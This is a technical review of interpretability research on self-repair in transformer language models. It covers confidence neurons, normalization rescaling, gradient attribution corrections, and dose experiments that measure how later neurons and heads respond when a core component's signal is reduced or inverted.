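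The closest published evidence concerns attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of a model's internal state. Researchers had often blamed normalization for the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues replaced the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts from the name task and compared the estimates with the actual effects. The errors were no smaller in the model without normalization. So when later layers can respond to an intervention, other nonlinear steps seem to matter more than normalization. The experiment didn't measure self-repair, but it suggests that much complicated behaviour would survive in models without normalization.

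### Neurons that act through the scale

So far, rescaling has been a side effect of deleting things. But models also change the scale in normal operation, through what researchers call confidence neurons or entropy neurons. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, so high entropy means low confidence.)

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons work. They sit in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, but they have little direct effect on any logit because they write almost entirely along a few directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has only about a dozen such directions out of 768.

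A confidence neuron's output makes the residual stream longer, which raises the normalization divisor and shrinks every logit. For example, if the neuron adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to a stream of length 100, the new length is about 104.4, and a gap of 10 between two logits shrinks to about 9.6. The higher-scoring token stays ahead, but its odds over the other token fall by about a third.

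Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once with the final normalization divisor free to change and once with it fixed, and measuring the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. For six confidence neurons in GPT-2 small, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, it made no significant difference. They also found confidence neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, so the mechanism isn't limited to LayerNorm or to very small models.

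These neurons hedge against confident errors. The strongest one in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is greatest on repeated text, where the model can copy what came before and makes very confident predictions. Limiting the neuron's activation to its usual level on such text reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%.

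Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the model without normalization. These neurons were also much weaker in the fine-tuned control, so the extra training caused part of the decline, but they lost their effect completely only when the variable divisor was removed. The model without normalization also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, a larger drop than Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons' effect alone can explain.

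Normalization may not be a purely passive source of repair. Stolfo and colleagues disabled L5H1, an attention head in GPT-2 small that helps to copy repeated text, by forcing it to attend to the first token. The strongest confidence neuron then became much less active. Since that neuron shrinks all the logits, its reduced activity should scale them up, which raises the correct token's logit if it is positive.

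This would resemble anti-erasure, except that the neuron opposes the whole prediction instead of one token. Rushing and Nanda's accounting would attribute the effect to the final normalization, because the neuron has almost no direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neuron's activity but not how much the logit recovered, so the size of this effect is unknown. But it means that freezing the scale can block a learned response as well as the automatic rescaling caused by a missing vector.

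### Holding the scale constant in gradients

Ablating components one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate their importance from gradients. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that ordinary gradients underestimate a component's importance when something else would compensate for its removal. One of their corrections treats every normalization divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, but leaves the forward pass unchanged. For the final normalization, the gradient becomes the token's direction u/S, including the part along the residual stream that the true gradient removes.

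Their full method adds two corrections. One stops the gradient from counting a component twice when it feeds both sides of a multiplication, and the other deals with a form of repair inside attention. They tested the method on a benchmark that keeps only the connections a method ranks highest and ablates the rest. It measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains with different numbers of connections kept. The average score rose from 0.93 with ordinary gradients to 2.13 with all three corrections. (Scores can exceed 1 because a partial model may leave out components that oppose the answer.) On a second measure, the distance from the full model's behaviour, the method only tied with the best earlier one.

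Edin and colleagues didn't report results for the constant scale alone on this benchmark. They tested the corrections separately on a task that needs less compute, which ranks the input words and measures how far the model's score for its answer drops when the top-ranked words are removed. Averaging their results over five models and six datasets gives the following scores, where higher is better.

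| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 0.38 |
| Constant scale only | 0.39 |
| All corrections except the constant scale | 0.55 |
| All corrections | 0.67 |

Used alone, the constant scale had almost no effect on average. It improved the score in 16 of the 30 model-dataset combinations and lowered it in 13. When added after the other two corrections, it raised the score by 0.12, and removing it from the full method lowered the score in 22 of the 30. One model, Qwen-2.5 3B, did as well or better without it on every dataset.

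This seems to conflict with Trędowicz and colleagues, who want to keep the normalization's gradient so that a component that only increases the residual stream's norm gets no credit. The disagreement is partly about what the gradient should estimate. If we remove a single component, the rescaling is part of the effect and belongs in the estimate. But the benchmark removes most of the model at once, so the rescaling after one small removal is a poor guide to how much each component contributes. The improvement therefore supports using a constant scale to rank components, but it is little evidence of how much normalization compensates for removing any one of them.

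### A similar effect inside attention

The repair inside attention that Edin and colleagues describe is also passive. An attention head scores each earlier position, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of what it reads at those positions. If we remove one position's score, softmax divides by a smaller total and all the other weights go up.

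Whether redistributing the attention weight repairs anything depends on what the other positions contain. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose contents are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we remove the first score, the second position gets the full weight and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

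The gradient shows the same thing. Let sⱼ be the weight of position j, aⱼ its score, and gⱼ the amount by which the logit z would change if that weight alone increased. Edin and colleagues derive

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the positions with substantial weight are equally useful, the differences in the bracket are close to zero, and so is the gradient. A gradient-based method would assign the score little importance, even if the logit depends heavily on those positions together.

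To see whether this happens in practice, they looked for important attention patterns in which every position with a weight above 0.01 was about equally useful. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these patterns, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of removing each alone. Because they selected cases where redistribution should occur, the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a typical ablation it repairs.

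Unlike the final rescaling, softmax redistribution can preserve an early head's indirect effect, but it doesn't replace the head's direct contribution to the logits. Suppose an early head helps a later one find a name that appears twice in the text. Without the early head, the later head may read the other copy, so its output hardly changes. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, self-repair is then about zero, whereas it might have been negative if the later head had failed. Redistribution can produce positive self-repair only if the attention weight moves to positions that favour the correct token more than the original ones did.

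## Experiments that vary how much signal is removed

The frozen-scale runs showed that later heads in GPT-2 small do change their output when earlier ones are missing, but did not show what kind of change this is. A later component may have been opposing the missing signal and stop when it is removed, or it may have been inactive and become active in response to the damage. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these cases because it measures the later component only with the signal and without it, and almost any rule for what happens in between fits two points.

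Ahmad and colleagues scaled the signal down in steps, through zero to negative values. They argue that self-repair is explained entirely by later components opposing the signal in fixed proportion, with or without an ablation. On this account, reducing the signal also reduces the opposition, which looks like repair. Their measurements support this for many of the neurons they tested, but are weaker evidence that no component ever switches on in response to an ablation.

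### A true-or-false task with an adjustable signal

The experiment uses the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contains a factual statement and asks whether it is true or false. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact at the end. The verdict margin is the average logit of the correct answer's spellings ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer's spellings, at the token right after "Answer:". Ahmad and colleagues kept only pairs where the model got both statements right, leaving 478 to 598 per model.

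In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carry much of this verdict. Llama's core is L18.n11065 (layer 18, neuron 11065), which promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". The other three models have two core neurons each. Giving the core the activation it has on the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%. This reverses the core's signal rather than removing it. If the margin responds linearly, removing the signal would reduce the margin by only about half as much.

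They then set the core to values along the line between its two activations:

activation = midpoint + dose × (own activation − partner's activation) / 2.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner.

| Dose | Core on the true statement | Core on the false partner | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 1 | Clean run |
| +0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Half the signal |
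| 0 | 2 | 2 | No information about which is true |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | Signal inverted |
| −3 | −1 | 5 | Inverted and exaggerated |

Ordinary ablations also produce doses on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. In the example, zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one, so it reverses the signal in one case and doubles it in the other. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large on pairs whose two activations are close together. In these models it reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from the same task gives roughly +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement text is true or false.

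### Measuring a later neuron at each dose

Ahmad and colleagues use nested interventions to measure a later neuron's contribution at a given dose. They set the core to the dose and record the margin. Then, keeping the core at that dose, they replace the later neuron's activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the partner's core is set to the same dose. The resulting drop in the margin is the neuron's contribution, which is positive if the neuron supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, this contribution includes the neuron's effects through components after it.

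The paper selects the later components from the weights, before any intervention, to avoid the selection problem described earlier. A component qualifies if its output vector promotes or suppresses a word for truth or falsity, in English or another language. The resulting list has 81 entries that come after the core and can respond to it. Of these, 54 are MLP neurons, and most of the rest are parts of attention heads. The paper calls them all directions because each writes along one fixed vector.

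The list is a small sample. In Qwen alone, 6,310 directions passed the word test, and the published fits cover 22 of them. (The core was not a blind choice either. The team had first noticed those neurons because their activations separate true from false statements so sharply.)

### The dose law

The proposed law is a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose.

The slope γ measures how strongly the later direction depends on the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the core, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on. The term "own" is the direction's contribution at dose 0, where the core carries no signal about the answer, so this contribution must come from information that reaches the direction by other routes.

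Llama's neuron L23.n8972, which suppresses "lie" and "lying", has an own term of −0.015 and a γ of −0.032. In the intact model (dose +1), the line gives −0.015 − 0.032 = −0.047, so the neuron pushes slightly against the correct verdict. When the core's signal is removed (dose 0), the neuron pushes against it less, at −0.015. When the signal is inverted (dose −1), the line gives −0.015 + 0.032 = +0.017. The core then pushes toward the wrong answer, and because the neuron works against the core, it pushes toward the right one.

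Here are the strongest examples from each model, with measured values averaged over true and false statements.

| Neuron | Own | γ | Line at +1 | Line at 0 | Line at −1 | Measured at +1 | Measured at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L23.n8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma L38.n7088 | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.848 | −0.195 | +0.458 | −1.07 | +0.54 |
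| Qwen L27.n13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 | −2.87 | −0.51 |
| Mistral L31.n8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 | −0.76 | +0.04 |

All four neurons still oppose the verdict when the core's signal is removed (dose 0), but less than when it is intact. Three of them start to support the verdict somewhere between removal and full inversion (dose −1), while Qwen's neuron still opposes it at full inversion.

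Gemma's neuron has a much larger effect than Llama's. The contribution of Llama's neuron changed by 0.064 logits over the whole range, while inverting the core removed about 2 logits per statement. At dose −1, overriding Gemma's neuron removed 31% of the remaining margin on true statements and 22% on false ones.

The own term also helps with the shared-cause problem, where a neuron opposes the answer for reasons unrelated to the ablated component. For L23.n8972, the core accounts for 0.032 of the 0.047 of opposition in the clean run, or 68%. The median share was only 39% across the 47 directions for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate it, so a typical direction's contribution in the clean run comes mostly from outside the core.

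### How well a straight line fits

Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) have a slope reliably different from zero. Seven of the other 13 show no sign of a slope, and six narrowly miss the threshold. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but this test checks only the slope, so a curved response could also pass.

The evidence that contributions change linearly with dose comes from doses the researchers left out of the fit. They fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1, with one slope per direction and separate own terms for true and false statements, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance. With a single own term for both kinds of statement, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

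This test can fail to detect a neuron that switches on only once the core's signal is gone. If a neuron's contribution stayed at 0 until the signal was completely removed at dose 0, then rose steadily to 1 at dose −1, a line fitted at +1, 0 and −1 would be off by only 8% of the neuron's range at the half doses. The paper's appendix has a better check, which predicts the value at dose 0 from the other four doses. That prediction would be off by 38% for the hypothetical neuron, but the median error for the real directions was again 9%. The typical direction therefore starts responding before the signal is completely gone.

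The responses aren't perfectly straight, though. Straight segments joining neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at half doses with about a quarter of the squared error of a single line. Beyond dose −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines.

The weights provide further support. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which each later direction reads the residual stream, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Directions with stronger alignment had steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model. The alignment can't predict the sign or exact value of γ, and it tracks a direction's clean contribution about as well as it tracks the slope. Still, its correlation with the slopes makes it unlikely that they are an artefact of the intervention.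 The same neurons also show the response in the four models' pretrained versions, before instruction tuning.

### What a straight line can hide

A negative slope doesn't show that a component was opposing anything in the clean run. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, erasure writes −x against a signal x, while a backup writes the signal's usual value u only when x is missing. The simplest smooth version of that backup writes u − x, which is also a straight line with slope −1. With u = 1 and x equal to the dose, erasure contributes −1 in the clean run (x = 1) and the backup contributes 0. When the signal is fully removed (x = 0), erasure contributes 0 and the backup contributes 1.

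| | Own | γ | At +1 | At 0 | At −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Smooth backup | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Both count as counterweights with the same slope, and only the own term distinguishes them. Most of the large counterweights in the four models have a negative own term, so they look like erasure plus some unrelated opposition. But Mistral's L24.n4907 has an own term of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. Its line gives a contribution of +0.002 in the clean run, +0.095 at dose 0 and +0.188 at dose −1. The neuron contributes almost nothing while the core is intact and supports the verdict once the core's signal is gone, as we would expect of a backup.

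Ahmad and colleagues could reply that the neuron's dependence on the core exists before any ablation, and the line does suggest that. But then the law describes a fixed, gradual dependence and doesn't show whether the component had an opposing effect.

There is also a subtler problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The contribution compares two statements, and a sharp threshold within each statement can cancel out of the comparison. Suppose the core neuron again has activations of 3 and 1, and a later neuron has an activation of 0 whenever the core neuron's activation is above 2. Otherwise, the later neuron's activation is 2 minus the core neuron's, and it adds that amount of support for "true".

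| Dose | Later neuron on the true statement | On the false partner | Contribution on the true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The contributions lie exactly on a line with γ = −1. On the true statement, however, the neuron activates only once the core's signal reverses. Ablating the core on a true statement does activate the neuron, but it is also active on false statements in the clean model, so it isn't a backup that activates only after damage. Plotting each neuron's activation against the dose, separately for the two statements, would show whether real counterweights behave this way.

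### The same test in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task, where they didn't choose the components themselves. The core consists of L9H6 and L9H9, two of the three name-copying heads, and the two names are swapped between the prompts in each pair. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that run late enough to respond, seven follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. None of the heads that run too early to respond passed the test.

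The copy-suppression head L10H7 has the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next steepest. Among the heads that earlier work had labelled backups, the steepest slope is −0.127, for L11H2, and two heads don't measurably respond.

The other suppressing head, L11H10, had a curved response instead of a linear one. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it reads the core largely through L10H7, whose output was also changing. When they controlled L10H7 together with the core, L11H10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep. This supports their explanation, but also means the response they measure for a component can depend on which other components they control.

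### Auditing the normalization

An intervention that changes the norm of the residual stream also changes every later component's effect on the logits, and this rescaling could be mistaken for a counterweight's response. Ahmad and colleagues checked for this in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using one strong counterweight and 50 pairs per model. They did not check Mistral.

If the only effect is that the final normalization multiplies everything by g = S/S′, a later neuron's contribution changes from E to g × E, a change of (g − 1) × E. Since g is positive, the contribution keeps its sign. If E is negative, amplification (g > 1) makes it more negative, so the neuron should oppose the verdict more strongly.

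The measurements look quite different from what rescaling would produce. On true statements at dose −1, the contribution of Gemma's neuron L38.n7088 went from −1.42 to +0.47, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the measured change.

Rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the observed change in a neuron's opposition. This maximum was for Qwen's L27.n13033 on true statements at dose −7, far beyond full inversion. The stream had grown there, giving a scaling factor g of 0.890, so rescaling alone would have weakened the neuron's opposition from −2.86 to about −2.55. That is a change of 0.31, compared with an observed change of 6.94. At dose −1, rescaling could explain at most 0.6%.

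These bounds apply to how the audited neurons respond to a swapped signal, not to a deleted one. In the earlier example, the stream had length 100, and deleting a vector of length 20 at right angles to the rest of it gave a ratio S/S′ of 1.021. Now suppose the core writes this vector, and on the partner statement writes one of the same length in the opposite direction. Swapping one for the other leaves the stream's length at exactly 100, so the normalization scale doesn't change. At dose −3 the core writes a vector of length 60, the stream grows to about 115, and the normalization shrinks every logit.

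The measured ratios are consistent with this. At dose −1 they lay between 0.99 and 1.08, and at larger doses they often fell below 1. The published ratios don't include dose 0, which comes closest to a deletion. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling occurs when a component is deleted and say that such experiments still need a frozen-scale control. So even by their account, self-repair after an ordinary ablation has at least two sources.

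The audit also covers only the final normalization, so it counts any effect of normalization inside later layers as part of the neuron's response.

### Layers that correct each other without any ablation

If opposition is a permanent feature of a model, it should be visible when nobody intervenes. Consistent with this, Patrawala and colleagues found that many layers write output that partly opposes the output of the layer just before them.

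The models learn this behaviour during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through, had appeared by 21%, and then spread to more layers. MLPs produce most of the opposition. The behaviour persists in Gemma 2, which normalizes each layer's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalizes only the output, so it isn't just an adjustment to normalization.

The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The responses fell into two clusters. In one, the layer cancelled the change almost completely, and in the other it amplified it by about half. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly.

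When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers. If the next layer had only stopped opposing that output, the similarity between the two should have risen only to about zero. This looks more like the smooth backup in the toy model, with a gradual response and a positive own term. They warn that such a large intervention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

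GPT-2 shows self-repair without this layer-to-layer pattern, so whole-layer correction can't be the general explanation, even if single neurons and heads behave in a similar way.

### Interaction terms in patching

The dose law treats γ as a fixed property of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give reasons to expect it to vary with context. They compare two ways of measuring what a component does, using a clean text and a corrupted one:

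- Removal runs the model on the clean text, gives the component its output from the corrupted text, and measures how much the answer margin falls.
- Restoration runs the model on the corrupted text, gives the component its clean output, and measures how much the margin rises.

The interaction term is the first number minus the second. It is zero if everything after the component responds linearly. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3 and restoring it raises the logit by 0.3, so the interaction term is zero.

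Restoring the name-copying head L9H9 in GPT-2 small added 2.575 logits, but removing it took away only 0.294, so the interaction is −2.281. Cancelling the same fraction of the head's signal in both cases can't produce this gap, so the amount of compensation must depend on what the rest of the model is doing.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the component's output moves between the two texts, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and how curved the later computation is. In six heads of GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly linearly as they moved the head's output away from its clean value. Its sign depended on the head's role, and was negative for L9H9 and positive for L8H6, an earlier head that helps steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name.

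This is consistent with the dose law, because a later head's contribution can vary linearly with the core's dose even if the slope depends on other components. For example, L10H7 lowered the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 after L8H6 was ablated.

The choice of text pairs also matters. When the corrupted prompt exchanged the two names, removal and restoration gave almost identical rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the two names in their GPT-2 test, and their true and false statements differ in a single fact, so they tested for linear effects where interactions should be smallest. Resampling from an unrelated text changes the model's activations much more, and nobody has shown that the effects remain linear there.

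The two studies can be compared head by head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much removing each head lowers the margin, first in the intact model and then after ablating the name-copying heads. A positive number means the head helps.

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name-copying heads | Slope γ in the dose experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
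| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |

The heads come in the same order in both experiments, which is encouraging because the methods and prompts differ. L10H7 and L11H2 had been hurting the answer and stopped after the ablation. L10H2 hadn't been hurting it, and became useful only after the ablation. All three are counterweights by their slopes, but only the first two fit the description of heads that stop opposing the answer.

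Interactions between heads can also increase the damage from ablation. Ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08, favouring the wrong name, when the circuit is ablated.

### One explanation for self-repair?

The strongest part of Ahmad and colleagues' case is that they measured how components picked in advance responded to several levels of signal removal, instead of only comparing the model before and after removal. Their results make it hard to argue that the large counterweights in the true-or-false task respond only once the core fails. These components already push against the verdict in the intact model, and they push less as the core's signal weakens, well before it is gone.

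The evidence is too narrow to extend this to self-repair in general. Apart from the small GPT-2 test, it comes from one task, which the model answers with one word at one position. The signal in that task has only two values, so every ablation of the core can be placed on a single scale. In ordinary text, a head's output may affect the choice among thousands of next tokens, and different later neurons may read different parts of that output. Ahmad and colleagues work out how to extend the dose idea to more than two classes, but they haven't tested the extension.

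In the models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later directions by more than the sum of the two separate effects, even within the task. If the responses were linear and independent, the effects would have added exactly. Ahmad and colleagues think that when they change only one core neuron, the other carries part of the signal.

They also say it would count against their account to find a component that doesn't depend on the core in the clean model and becomes active only after an ablation. Their results don't rule out such components, and their list is a poor place to look for them because it contains only directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. A dormant backup could sit several steps before the output, or act by changing where a later head attends, and its output vector needn't resemble any word.
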